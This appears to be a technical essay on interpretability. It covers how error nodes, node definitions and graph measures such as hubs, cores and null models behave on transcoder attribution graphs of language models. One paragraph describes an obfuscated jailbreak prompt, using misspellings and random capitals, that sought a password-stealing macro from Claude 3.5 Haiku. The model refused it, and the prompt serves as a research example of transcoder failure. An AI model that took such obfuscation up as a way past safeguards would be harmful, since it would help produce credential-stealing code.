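PageRank here follows edge direction, with a 15% chance of a random jump at each step. Betweenness ignores edge weights, the 2-core ignores direction, and the path length is an average weighted by the strength of each path.

When *r* stays in the graph, it ties with *a* for the highest out-degree and belongs to the 2-core, although what it represents is unknown. Its betweenness is always zero because no path enters it, but the paths that start there add to the betweenness of *a* and *b*. The distortion of cores can be much larger in a real graph. On a ten-token prompt, a feature in the last layer of the 18-layer model could have 160 error nodes among its neighbours, while a feature in the first layer would have none, so late features could end up in the core largely because of error nodes.

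Deleting the error node *r* without rescaling leaves the influence of *a* and *b* unchanged. The same holds in any attribution graph, because an error node has no incoming edges and so no path between two other nodes can pass through it. Path lengths between the remaining nodes also stay the same, although degrees fall and the core can shrink.

This treatment is easy to get wrong. After the deletion, the inputs to *b* sum to 0.5 instead of 1, and they need to stay that way. The pseudocode that Ameisen and colleagues published normalises every node's inputs each time it calculates influence, so an analyst who deletes the errors before running it will accidentally rescale the remaining inputs. The same happens with PageRank on a graph with its arrows reversed, because it makes the probabilities of leaving each node sum to 1.

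Rescaling reverses the ranking of the two features. Feature *a* is now the only source of input to *b*, so its influence rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.0, while *b* stays at 0.75. Rescaling assumes that the unexplained half of *b*'s input came from the same sources as the explained half, which is a strong assumption about input the transcoder missed. It also strengthens long paths through badly reconstructed nodes the most. The route from *e* through *a* and *b* strengthens from 0.28 to 0.75, while the shorter route through *a* alone goes from 0.19 to 0.25. The replacement score rises to 1, although the transcoder is no better.

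Merging makes a difference only when a graph has several error nodes in a layer. Suppose *r* were two nodes at different token positions, one feeding *a* and the other feeding *b*. Their influence scores would be 0.156 and 0.375, both below the embedding's 0.469. Merged, they would score 0.531 and outrank it. The merged node would also have a higher out-degree and so look more like a hub. But merging would reduce the late feature's error neighbours from 160 to 16, which limits the error nodes' effect on other nodes' degrees and on cores.

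Merging can also hide errors that cancel. If *a* received 3 from *e*, +1 from one error node and −1 from another, *e* would supply 60% of its normalised input before merging and 100% after. When nothing cancels, merging doesn't affect influence or path lengths between features. *DifFRACT* merges errors this way, with separate nodes for the image and text parts of the model, and never prunes them.

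The best compromise for ranking features is probably to include error nodes when calculating influence but exclude them from degree counts, cores and lists of hubs. Including them in the calculation avoids attributing the unexplained share of influence to other nodes, but it doesn't recover any links that the errors hide.

Some researchers avoid error nodes by explaining text generated by the model with transcoders in place. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) does this with transcoders trained to capture the difference between two related models. However, the resulting graphs describe the model with transcoders, and explaining text from the original target model would require error nodes again.

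### When error differs between prompts

Comparisons between groups of prompts can be misleading under all of these treatments, because a transcoder can be more accurate on one group than on another. Suppose two groups have identical wiring among their features, but errors supply 10% of each node's input in one group and 30% in the other. Four steps back from the output, 66% of walks have not yet reached an error node in the low-error group, compared with 24% in the high-error group. Early features therefore have nearly three times as much influence in the low-error group. Pruning would probably remove more of them from the high-error graphs, which would then look smaller and shallower. Rescaling would fix this example, but only because the errors are spread evenly over the nodes.

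Differences this large occur in *DifFRACT*, where error nodes supply an average of 30.1% of the input to image features and 3.5% of the input to text features in the same model (both figures include truncation error). Unfamiliar input can have a similar effect. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) gave averages over whole conversation turns to an autoencoder trained on single-token activations, and its normalised error rose from 0.162 to 0.355.

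Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses an obfuscated jailbreak prompt for a password-stealing macro, written with misspellings and random capitals. In the attribution graph, almost all the nodes on the obfuscated words are error nodes. Features related to refusal are active at the end of the prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had activated them. They note that the transcoder was likely to do badly on a prompt so unlike typical text. Deleting the error nodes would make the graph look almost disconnected from the prompt, but this wouldn't mean that the obfuscated words had no effect on the model. Milder versions of this problem are common. Lindsey and colleagues say that error nodes are often too prevalent for researchers to trace the important circuits.

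Reconstruction error could confound any study that uses network measures to tell groups of prompts apart, such as Zhao and colleagues' comparison of correct and incorrect reasoning steps. Models may make more mistakes on unusual inputs, which may also be the ones that transcoders reconstruct worst. A network measure could then predict mistakes because it tracks reconstruction error, even if correct and incorrect steps had the same connectivity in the original model.

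To rule this out, a study should at least report reconstruction error and both scores for each group, and how much these vary across prompts. It should report truncation error separately, since a fixed cap on features will cut off more of the graph for long prompts. It should also check how well the share of influence from errors separates the groups by itself. If that share does nearly as well as the network measures, there is little reason to think the measures reflect connectivity. Repeating the analysis with errors kept, and again with errors deleted and the rest rescaled, would show whether the result depends on how errors are handled.

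Comparing only prompts with similar amounts of error is worthwhile, but it can remove real differences between groups. A model may use rare mechanisms on unusual prompts, and the transcoder may miss those mechanisms because they are rare. Matching on error would then discard the prompts on which the groups differ most.

A more direct test is to keep the prompts and change the transcoder. The analyst can rebuild the low-error group's graphs with a smaller, less accurate transcoder whose errors are about as large as the other group's. If the two groups' connectivity then looks alike, transcoder quality could explain the original difference. If the gap remains, that explanation becomes less likely, though a smaller transcoder also has different features, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of error size. The analyst can also check the result on graphs built directly from neurons,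 which have no error nodes.

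## What should count as one node?

Rebuilding a graph from neurons removes the error nodes, but it also changes what counts as a node, and every node's degree depends on that definition. No single number of nodes is correct for a concept such as Texas. It can have a separate node for each token where it is active, each variant the transcoder learned and each layer that repeats it, or a researcher can group all of these into one node.

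### One feature at several tokens

Ameisen and colleagues define a node as a feature at one token position, so a feature active at five tokens is five nodes. Suppose each of the five has edges to four later nodes. Merging them gives a node with an out-degree of 4 if they all have the same targets, or 20 if no two share a target. A feature that is active throughout the prompt can therefore become a hub after merging, even if none of its copies was one.

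The simplest way to merge is to add up the edge weights:

$$\bar{A}_{s \to t} = \sum_p A_{(s,p) \to t},$$

where $(s,p)$ is feature $s$ at position $p$. *DifFRACT*, the June 2026 study of an image-generation model, merges this way because an image has 1,024 positions and the question is usually which features took part, not where. Merging cut the number of nodes about twelvefold in graphs for image features and sixfold in graphs for text features.

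Adding edge weights preserves the total but can hide contributions that cancel. If $s$ contributes +3 to a target at one position and −2.8 at another, the merged edge is only 0.2. Merging does more damage before tracing than after it, because tracing works backwards and computes inputs only for the sources that look important. If the researcher merges first, $s$ looks negligible, so its inputs never get computed and a feature that acts only through $s$ never enters the graph. *DifFRACT* therefore traces each position separately and merges afterwards. However, it prunes the merged graph, so the 0.2 edge can still disappear. *DifFRACT* didn't find cancellation to be the main limitation for the features it examined. An analyst can check for cancellation by comparing each merged weight with the sum of the absolute values of the weights that were added.

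Patching graphs have the same problem. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) ranked GPT-2 Small's edges on the Mary-and-John task in two ways, once by adding absolute scores and once by first adding signed scores within each prompt. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two methods, compared with 3.9% between different subsets of the data ranked by the same method.

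Summing absolute values across positions prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling, but it favours edges with small scores at many positions. An edge that scores 0.1 at each of 20 positions totals 2, so it ranks above an edge with a single score of 1.5. Ranking edges by their largest score at any position instead of the sum changed the top 1% by 17.5%.

Keeping positions separate avoids both problems, but GPT-2 Small's 144 heads then become 2,160 nodes on a 15-token prompt. The resulting circuits can still be smaller. On the later-year task, Haklay and colleagues matched the faithfulness of ordinary circuits with orders of magnitude fewer edges, because they could keep an edge at some positions and drop it at others.

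### One concept split into several features

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked in its transcoder for a general "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them. They found only features that were active on some of the prompts, and the features seemed to get less general as the transcoder got larger.

This is *feature splitting*. Each piece may be meaningful, for example as a different context in which "during" comes next, but splitting divides a hub's connections among the pieces. A related problem is *feature absorption*, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a general feature for US cities might respond to all of them except New York and Los Angeles, so it would be missing from the graph for a prompt about New York.

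The effect on degree depends partly on whether the pieces are active together. In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, and all three promote the same later nodes. Suppose a single feature would have contributed 0.3 to each of ten targets, but three features contribute 0.1 each instead. A cut-off of 0.05 keeps all thirty edges, so the graph has three hubs instead of one and each target has two more incoming edges. A cut-off of 0.2 removes all thirty edges, so the graph loses the hub that the single feature would have formed.

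Splitting can also produce a core. In a chain of three features, A to B to C, the highest core is a 1-core. If each feature splits into three copies that keep all its connections, every copy has at least three neighbours and the nine nodes form a 3-core. The model's computation hasn't changed, but an analyst who compared two models using transcoders of different sizes could easily mistake the new core for a difference between the models.

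A smaller transcoder would split concepts less, but it would also capture less of the computation and leave more of it in error nodes.

### One feature repeated across layers

Per-layer transcoders can also turn a feature that persists across layers into a chain of near-copies. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that each layer's transcoder can learn the feature again. Later layers may have to amplify a feature for it to persist, because in many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and information that isn't amplified shrinks relative to the rest of the stream.

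A cross-layer transcoder can replace the chain of seven Copenhagen features with one feature, which changes degrees as well as path lengths. If each of the seven has edges to two nodes outside the chain, none of them is a hub, but the feature that replaces them could have 14 targets.

If the seven are one piece of information, the hub is arguably correct. But the cross-layer graph also loses the chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other in turn. Such mutual reinforcement between groups of features is the kind of structure that anyone looking for a connective core hopes to find.

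*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives a reason to expect such losses. In a toy model that computes a Boolean function by a known circuit, cross-layer transcoders could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same behaviour. Common sparsity penalties can favour this replacement. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use depends on a feature's activation and the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. Four decoder vectors of length 1 have a concatenated length of 2, so one early feature that writes to four layers incurs at most half the penalty of four equally active features that each write to one. The evidence that this happens in real language models is preliminary.

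Per-layer graphs are also a risky default, because if the transcoder misses one feature in a long chain, the path breaks there and everything earlier in the chain loses its connection to the output. Published graphs use both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. According to Neuronpedia, the open Circuit Tracer library started with per-layer transcoders and added cross-layer ones later, so two graphs of the same sentence in the same model may have different kinds of node.

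### Grouping features into supernodes

Researchers often undo splitting and repetition by grouping related features into a supernode. Ameisen and colleagues do this by hand. They group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to make. They compute the edge from a source group $S$ to a target group $T$ as a weighted average over the target's features:

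$$E(S, T) = \sum_{t \in T} w_t \sum_{s \in S} A'_{ts}, \qquad w_t = \frac{f_t}{\sum_{u \in T} f_u}.$$

Here $A'_{ts}$ is the normalised weight of the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$, and $f_t$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from outside its own group. Suppose the target group has two features. The first gets 80% of its input from the source group and the rest from other nodes outside the target group, so its $f$ is 1. The second gets 40% from the source group and 60% from the first feature, so its $f$ is 0.4. The weight of the edge between the groups is (1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4) / 1.4 = 0.69. The second feature has less weight in this average because most of its input comes from inside its own group.

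The groups are subjective, and researchers check them mainly by intervening on the model. In the acronym example, suppressing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" group weakened the "say DA_" group, as the graph predicted. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their decoder vectors and by their edges, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed. Three later projects automate the grouping in different ways.

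In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues group neurons by *attribution profile*, which records how much each input token contributed to a neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each output logit. Two neurons count as similar only if both halves of the profile match. The score is the harmonic mean of the two halves' similarities, so 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18 instead of the ordinary average of 0.5. The researchers choose the number of groups by hand. With 64 groups on questions about state capitals, almost no pair of neurons in the same group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10–23% of pairs under standard clustering methods. However, the groups were not well separated, with a silhouette score of 0.19 out of a maximum of 1.

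Birardi and Paulo group features by their responses to four or five *probe prompts*, which keep the original sentence's structure but change its content. For example, one feature peaks on "is" in the sentence about Dallas. Across the probes it peaks on "is", "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital", so the method labels it "say capital". When they tried to redirect the model's answer to Austin, human-made groups for Dallas did about as well as the automatic ones, succeeding for 38 states compared with 40. The features they suppressed for the original state came from the automatic method in both cases, so the comparison tests only half of each intervention. Across all 2,450 pairs of states, the automatic groups succeeded 72.8% of the time. The same method succeeded 77.8% of the time on questions about book authors but only 18.9% on questions about painters.

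The simplest approach, from *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), is to have a language model describe each feature and then sort the descriptions into groups. This produced a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling it made the answer more likely. The method doesn't use each feature's layer, position or edges.

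### How grouping can create a hub

Suppose three features each have edges to four targets, with no targets in common. None of the features is a hub, but a group containing all three has 12 targets. The same degrees could result from the transcoder splitting one real hub into three features. The analyst can't distinguish these cases by degree alone and needs other evidence that the three features belong together.

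The supernode formula adds over the features in the source group but averages over those in the target group. If six similar features each supply 10% of a target's input, their group has an edge of 0.6, while a group with only one of them has an edge of 0.1. Adding similar features to the target group would leave the edge unchanged. Out-strength therefore grows with group size while in-strength doesn't, which can make large groups look stronger as sources. In the acronym graph, the "say D_" group has six features and "say _A" has one. Ameisen and colleagues cite this as part of why suppressing "say _A" had little effect until they made the intervention five times as strong.

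Group size can depend heavily on the grouping procedure. Patel and colleagues compared their groups with groups made by people on 15 graphs, varying how many of the most influential features they gave the language model. The last column shows how often another language model, given a group's description, identified which of ten features belonged to that group.

| Features shown | Groups per graph | Features per group | Correct picks |
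|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | 6.6 | 4.9 | 66.6% |
| 50 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 80.8% |
| 100 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 83.1% |
| 200 | 8.1 | 11.6 | 81.9% |
| All | 8.3 | 26.4 | 93.4% |

Showing more features mostly made the existing groups bigger. The interpretability score never fell below that of the human grouping, so it can't be used to detect when groups have become too large for a comparison of degrees. Interventions can't be used to determine the right size either. For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo's method put 458 features into eight groups, an average of 57 each, while the human version had 21 features in five groups. Intervening on either set of groups redirected the model almost equally well.

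Grouping across layers can also create loops. If all the Copenhagen features are merged into one node and all the Denmark features into another, the alternating chain becomes two nodes that point at each other. The sum that defines influence then has infinitely many terms, and methods that assume the graph has no loops stop working.

A useful control is to check whether the supposed hub has unusually many connections compared with random groups that have the same number of features from the same layers. Birardi and Paulo matched random features this way in their interventions, and the same design would work for degrees.

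### Choosing a definition and testing another

Before computing any hub scores, an analyst should fix the node definition, including the transcoder, the rule for merging positions and the grouping procedure. Otherwise, the analyst can too easily keep adjusting the groups until an expected hub appears. The analyst should then repeat the ranking under at least one other definition and report all the results.

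Merging positions keeps the same features, so their ranks before and after can be compared directly. Comparing graphs from different transcoders is harder because the features may have no exact counterparts. The comparison then has to match concepts, for example by checking whether features for Texas rank near the top in both graphs. Transcoder graphs could also be compared with the neuron graphs of Arora and colleagues. Patel and colleagues ran their grouping method on both transcoder features and neurons for the same 100 questions, so the same procedure can label both.

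A hub can fail such a test without being an error. If a cross-layer hub becomes a chain of seven weaker nodes in the per-layer graph, the model may be maintaining one piece of information over many layers. That would show that the information persists, but not that it reaches an unusually wide range of other processes.

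## Which hub and core measures make sense on these graphs?

Most hub and core measures come from work on social networks, the web and brains, where almost any node could connect to any other. In an attribution graph, edges can run only from earlier layers to later ones, and from a token position to the same or a later position. The edges also have signs and weights, and the graph contains only nodes and edges that lead to the chosen output. These constraints raise some nodes' scores regardless of what the model has learned, and they rule out certain kinds of core. Patching graphs have the same constraints, except that they usually merge token positions.

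### Degree depends on the layer

Suppose a model has 10 layers with 20 active features each, all at one token position. The table shows how many sources and targets a single feature could have, and how many pairs of other features it could lie between.

| Layer of the feature | Possible sources | Possible targets | Pairs it could lie between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 180 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | 140 | 5,600 |
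| 5 | 80 | 100 | 8,000 |
| 8 | 140 | 40 | 5,600 |
| 10 | 180 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking by out-degree therefore favours early features, and ranking by in-degree favours late ones. Adding the two degrees removes the bias here, because every feature has 180 possible partners. This doesn't work for longer prompts. With five tokens, a first-layer feature has 900 possible targets if it is at the first token and 180 if it is at the last.

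Dividing each degree by the number of possible partners gives a fairer ranking, as does comparing a feature only with others at the same layer and position. The divided scores are noisier near the ends of the model. A feature in layer 9 has only 20 possible targets, so a single edge changes its score by five percentage points.

Weighted in-degree is no use as a hub measure. The signed weights entering a feature add up to its pre-activation (apart from any bias), so their sum only measures how strongly the prompt drives that feature. After the normalisation used to calculate influence, the weights entering each feature add up to 1, so weighted in-degree is the same for every feature. Weighted out-degree still differs between features, so it is more useful.

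### Influence is a form of Katz centrality

Katz centrality, which dates from the 1950s, scores a node by all the walks that leave it, with longer walks usually counting for less. *Perron-Frobenius Theory in Nearly Linear Time* (2018) writes it as

$$x = \alpha M x + b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = (I - \alpha M)^{-1} b,$$

where $x$ lists the scores, $M$ holds the edge weights, $b$ gives each node a starting score, and $\alpha$ is the attenuation, the factor by which each extra step shrinks a walk's contribution. Let $M$ hold the normalised weights of an attribution graph, with one row per source. If $b$ is 1 for the output and 0 elsewhere, and $\alpha$ is 1, then $x$ gives every other node's influence on the output.

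With an attenuation of 1, the sum over walks often may not converge on an ordinary network, because walks can go round a loop forever. *Anticipating Activity in Social Media Spikes* (2014) gives the usual condition for convergence, $\alpha < 1/\rho(M)$, where the spectral radius $\rho(M)$ is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of $M$. An acyclic graph has no loops, so all its eigenvalues are zero and any attenuation works.

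An attenuation of 1 is allowed, but it is still a choice. In the five-node graph from earlier sections, it gives *b* an influence of 0.75 and *a* an influence of 0.625, a ratio of 1.2. With an attenuation of 0.5, the scores are 0.375 and 0.219, and the ratio rises to 1.7 because *a* depends more on an indirect path. Attribution graphs predict the effects of interventions less well over longer distances, which is a reason to give long paths less weight. An analyst could at least check whether the top features keep their ranks at a lower attenuation.

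Influence also doesn't measure how widely a feature broadcasts, since one strong edge can outweigh fifty weak ones.

### PageRank depends on direction and dead ends

PageRank adds division by degree and occasional random jumps to Katz centrality. Influence already includes a similar division because it normalises each node's inputs. The backward random walk that gives the influence scores is a version of PageRank with no random jumps and a return to the output at every dead end. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) likewise treats Katz centrality and PageRank as different weightings of the same underlying matrix. Finding the same hubs with both measures is therefore not independent confirmation.

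Other versions can give very different rankings. In the six-node drawing from the first section, *a* and *b* lead to *c*, which leads through *d* or *e* to *f*. Node *f* ranks first when the random walker follows the arrows, but it ranks last, and *c* first, when the walker goes against them.

The scores also depend on the rule for dead ends. With a 15% chance of a random jump at each step, *c*'s score is 58% of *f*'s if a walker stuck at *f* jumps to any node at random. If the walker returns to *a* or *b* instead, *c* and *f* tie. An attribution graph read backwards has a dead end at every embedding and error node, so an analyst needs to report both the direction and the dead-end rule.

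Eigenvector centrality, which scores a node based on its neighbours' scores, gives no usable ranking when the only eigenvalue is zero.

### Betweenness favours the middle layers

As the table shows, a feature in layer 5 could lie between 8,000 pairs of other features, while a feature in the first or last layer cannot lie between any. We should therefore expect high betweenness in the middle layers of a model even without any special structure.

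Betweenness also depends heavily on pruning. Before pruning, nearly every allowed pair of features has a direct edge, so shortest paths rarely pass through other features and all scores are close to zero. A feature gains betweenness when pruning removes weak direct edges that bypass it, so a higher score may reflect only a stricter cut-off.

Using the weights avoids some of this. If an edge's length is the negative logarithm of its normalised weight, the shortest path is the strongest one. In the five-node graph, logarithmic lengths reverse the ranking of *a* and *b*, with *a* falling from 2.5 to 2 and *b* rising from 0.5 to 3. But this method still counts only the strongest path between each pair of nodes, even when many others are only slightly weaker.

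Sabrin and Dovrolis (2016), in *The Hourglass Effect in Hierarchical Dependency Networks*, propose a measure for acyclic graphs that counts every path from a source to a target. They define the path centrality of a node $v$ as

$$P(v) = P_S(v) \times P_T(v),$$

where $P_S(v)$ is the number of paths from sources to $v$ and $P_T(v)$ is the number from $v$ to targets. In the six-node drawing, *c* scores 2 × 2 = 4, which is every path from start to finish.

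On an attribution graph, path centrality has to sum path strengths instead of counting paths. Its first factor is then 1 for every feature, because all of a feature's normalised input traces back to embeddings and error nodes. Path centrality therefore equals influence, so *b*'s influence of 0.75 means that 75% of the total path strength reaching the output runs through *b*.

Counting only paths from the prompt puts *a* ahead of *b* in the five-node graph. The embedding *e* supplies 75% of the input to *a* and, through *a*, 37.5% of the input to *b*. All the path strength from *e* runs through *a*, but only 60% of it runs through *b*. The usual ranking puts *b* ahead because it also counts paths from the error node.

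### Absolute values hide inhibition

Setting negative weights to zero is an alternative to taking absolute values when a measure requires positive weights. Li and colleagues did this with correlations between attention heads before looking for communities. In an attribution graph, this would lose any feature that works only by suppressing a suppressor.

Katz scores don't require either step on an acyclic graph, because the sum over signed paths still ends at the longest path. The analyst can divide each edge by the total absolute input to its target, as before, but keep its sign. Suppose the edge from *a* to *y* in the five-node graph is −1 instead of 1. The direct path from *a* contributes −0.25 and the path through *b* contributes +0.375, so the signed influence of *a* is 0.125, while its absolute influence is still 0.625. Reporting the positive and negative totals separately distinguishes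 a feature with opposing effects from one with almost no effect.

### Why a connective core cannot appear

In a *k*-core, every node has at least *k* neighbours inside the group. On a directed graph, the analyst has to decide whether to count sources, targets or both as neighbours. Counting only sources or only targets gives an empty core on any acyclic graph, even for *k* = 1, because every group of nodes has an earliest member with no source inside the group and a latest member with no target inside it.

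Only the k-core that ignores edge direction is left, and it mostly detects density. If three layers have four features each, and every feature is connected to all the features in the other two layers, then each feature has eight neighbours. The twelve features therefore form an 8-core, even though information passes through them only once.

A rich club needs a similar decision, because selecting hubs by out-degree favours early features, while selecting them by in-degree favours late ones. The formula for density among the hubs also has to count only possible edges. Two hubs in layer 3 and three in layer 10 can have at most six edges between them, but the usual formula for directed graphs allows for 20, so the rich club would score only 0.3 even with all six present. Token positions can reduce the number of possible edges further.

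The hubs in Shanahan's connective core must be densely connected and also exchange information with one another. In a directed graph, this corresponds to a *strongly connected component*, a group in which every node can reach every other by following the arrows. The graph of one forward pass is acyclic, so each of these components is a single node. A core defined by mutual exchange therefore can't appear in that graph, and its absence isn't evidence about how the model works.

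A transformer's attribution graph has no loops partly because of how researchers draw it. A brain's wiring diagram has loops because it shows each region as one node at all times. If it had a separate node for each region at each moment, it would have no loops either. An analyst could try to merge related features from different layers of a transformer in the same way. But successive layers have different weights, so it is less clear that the merged features are one unit.

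A model also feeds each token it generates back in as input, which creates a loop across forward passes. The loop runs through the generated text, so each pass sends back only one token.

### A bottleneck as the feed-forward substitute

The closest structure that an acyclic graph can contain is a bottleneck, a small set of nodes through which most paths run. Sabrin and Dovrolis define the core of an acyclic network as the smallest set of nodes that covers a chosen share of all source-to-target paths. Finding the best set is computationally hard, so they approximate it:

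1. Add the node with the highest path centrality to the core.
2. Remove that node from the network and recalculate the path centrality of the rest.
3. Repeat until the core covers enough paths.

Removing each chosen node prevents double counting. If three features form a chain and lie on exactly the same paths, only one of them enters the core.

In OpenSSH, a program for secure remote login, three of 1,300 functions cover 80% of the paths. Sabrin and Dovrolis judge whether a core is unusually small by comparing its size $C$ with the size $C_f$ of the core in a flat version of the network, where every source connects directly to its targets. Their score, $H = 1 - C/C_f$, is close to 1 for a strong bottleneck and is 0.77 for OpenSSH.

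This score is always 0 on a graph with only one output, because the output lies on every path and so forms a complete core by itself in both the real network and the flat one. To avoid this, an analyst could exclude the output and the embeddings from the core, then compare the core's size with that in randomised graphs. But features just before the output would still tend to look like a bottleneck, because every path converges there. Tracing several outputs from the same run would be a better test, since a shared bottleneck would have to lie on paths to all of them.

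A bottleneck also differs from a connective core because its members don't need links to each other, and nothing they send out can return to them. A bottleneck might only relay information from one word in the prompt to the answer, so to count as anything like a broadcaster, it should also receive from many different sources and reach many different targets. It doesn't have to be in the middle of the network. In six real networks, the core's average position ranged from 0.12 to 0.74, on a scale from 0 at the sources to 1 at the targets.

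Work that doesn't use graph measures provides some evidence of broadcasting in language models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, identified directions in Claude models' activations that make particular words more likely to appear later. In the middle layers, the next MLP block amplified these directions up to about ten times as much as random directions. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see several close similarities to the human workspace. In Claude, the broadcast runs forward through the layers, without the recurrent loops found in brains.

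### Small-world measures

Small-world measures combine clustering and path length, and both need adjusting for these graphs. Clustering depends on triangles, and the only possible triangle in an acyclic graph is a *feed-forward loop*, in which A affects C both directly and through B. Features in the same layer can't connect to each other, which limits how clustered any feature's neighbours can be.

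Path length is harder to define because at least half of all ordered pairs have no directed path between them. Nothing in layer 8 can reach layer 3, for example. The analyst can average over only the connected pairs or ignore direction. Without direction, two features that both feed the output are two steps apart, even if neither can affect the other. Direct connections across many layers also make paths short in any transformer. A small-world index is therefore hard to interpret unless the random graphs used for comparison have the same ordering constraints.

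### What a null model should preserve

Karrer and Newman (2009), in *Random graph models for directed acyclic networks*, argue that the order of the nodes is more fundamental to these networks than the lack of loops, which follows from it. Their null model keeps the order of the nodes and every node's in-degree and out-degree. For a circuit graph, their procedure amounts to visiting the nodes from first to last and connecting each incoming edge to a randomly chosen free outgoing slot on an earlier node.

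A transformer has a more complicated order, because layer and token position both matter. Swapping edges is easier in that case:

1. Pick two edges at random and exchange their sources.
2. Keep the change only if both new edges run to a later layer, don't run to an earlier token, and don't duplicate an existing edge.
3. Repeat until the graph no longer resembles the original.

This preserves all the in-degrees and out-degrees, and therefore the density. If each weight stays with its target, every node's normalised inputs still add up to 1. Weighted out-degrees change, but exchanging only edges of similar weight limits the change. Exchanging features only with features, and error nodes only with error nodes, keeps each target's share of unexplained input roughly the same.

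The properties that a null model preserves can determine the result. *Exploring the randomness of Directed Acyclic Networks* (Goñi, Corominas-Murtra and colleagues, 2010) compared four ways of randomising three real networks: a worm's cell lineage, a set of citations, and a tree of PhD students and advisers. It measured how disordered the connections between nodes of different degrees were. The real networks were generally less disordered than the random ones when the randomisation kept only each node's total degree, but most of the difference disappeared when it kept in-degree and out-degree separately.

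A null model can also be too strict. The six-node drawing is the only possible arrangement with its degrees and layers, so the bottleneck at *c* can't be stronger than chance under this null model. Goñi and colleagues measure the share of links that differ between the original and randomised graphs, and a study of circuit graphs could also report this share.

A null model cannot test a property it preserves. If every node keeps its degree, a hub has the same degree in every random graph, so the test can assess the hub's betweenness or its links to other hubs but not its degree. Testing degree requires a looser null model that preserves layers and density but lets individual degrees vary.

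Some bottleneck measures have the same limitation. Karrer and Newman define flux as the number of edges that cross a given point in the order, so a dip marks a bottleneck. In citations between US Supreme Court opinions, three dips match known shifts in the court's legal philosophy. But the degrees and the order determine the flux, so every graph from their null model has the same dips.

### A census of three-node patterns

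An unreviewed post on 99 public attribution graphs from Neuronpedia shows how much can go wrong with the null model. LessWrong's automatic screen rejected the post under a rule against work that relies on language models. The post counts all 16 possible patterns of arrows among three nodes and compares the counts with those in 1,000 rewired versions of each graph. It reports each difference as a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the average for the rewired versions.

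Feed-forward loops were more common than expected by chance in all 99 graphs, with an average z-score of 25.7. Five patterns with two-way edges were much rarer than expected by chance in at least 99% of graphs, with average z-scores between −15 and −17.

The second result can't be right if the null model works as described. According to the post, the rewired graphs keep all edges pointing from earlier to later layers. Ten of the 16 patterns contain a two-way edge or a loop, so they can't occur in an attribution graph or in a graph rewired this way. Both counts would be zero with no variation, which would leave the z-score undefined. A z-score of −15 requires many of the rewired graphs to contain two-way edges, so the code probably didn't enforce the layer order.

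This also casts doubt on the main finding. In a graph that respects layer order, every triangle is a feed-forward loop. If the directions are random, a quarter of triangles are cycles, and two-way edges turn others into different patterns. The rewired graphs therefore probably contained too few feed-forward loops, which would exaggerate how over-represented these loops are in the real graphs.

The comparisons between tasks have the same problem. The post reports nearly the same z-score profile for all types of task, with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.998. Large negative scores for impossible patterns would make any set of acyclic graphs look alike. The post also reports significant differences between tasks in 11 of the 16 patterns. Only six patterns can occur in an acyclic graph, so at least five of the 11 have a count of zero in every real graph. Differences in those five can only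 come from the rewired graphs, perhaps because graphs are larger for some tasks than for others.

The graphs and the code are public, so repeating the census with a correct null model should be easy. Feed-forward loops may still be more common than expected by chance, because information can take many routes of different lengths through a transformer. But pruning could also explain the excess, unless the analyst randomised the graphs before pruning them.

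## What happens when graphs from many prompts are combined before measuring?

The LessWrong census counted patterns in each of 99 graphs and then averaged the scores. Merging the graphs first and counting once can pick out different hubs, and the merged graph can contain a core that none of the original graphs has.

A claim about a model's hubs needs to combine evidence from many prompts. One attribution graph covers one run of the model, so a feature with many connections may be a hub only for that prompt. For example, a Texas feature could have the most neighbours in the graph for the Dallas question and be absent from the graph for a question about Lyon. Lindsey and colleagues make a similar point about algorithms, noting that discoveries such as the trigonometric structure of addition in language models often come from studying many related prompts together. They suggest merging graphs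 as future work.

### Two orders, different hubs

An analyst has graphs for ten prompts. Feature *h* has two neighbours in every graph and never the same neighbour twice. Feature *g* appears in only one graph, where it has fifteen neighbours.

| Method | Degree of *h* | Degree of *g* | Top hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge all edges, then count | 20 | 15 | *h* |
| Count in each graph, then average over all ten | 2 | 1.5 | *h* |
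| Count in each graph, then average over graphs with the feature | 2 | 15 | *g* |
| Keep only edges found in all ten graphs, then count | 0 | 0 | neither |

The merged graph (the union) and the plain average agree here only because *h* has different neighbours on different prompts. If *h* had the same two neighbours on every prompt, its average degree would still be 2, but its degree in the union would fall from 20 to 2, and *g* would be the union's top hub. A union therefore ranks features higher when their connections vary from prompt to prompt.

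The right number depends on the claim. A degree of 20 means that *h* can connect to many different features across prompts, but it never reaches more than two at once, so it doesn't broadcast in the sense of global workspace theory. Feature *g* does reach fifteen at once, but only on a single prompt. An average over only the graphs that contain a feature should come with the number of those graphs, because one unusual prompt can determine the result.

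Averaging the graphs before measuring gives the same result as measuring each graph and averaging the results, if the measure only adds up edge weights. For example, a feature's total outgoing weight in the averaged graph equals the average of its totals in the separate graphs. The two results can differ for measures that depend on a cut-off, a path or a minimum number of neighbours.

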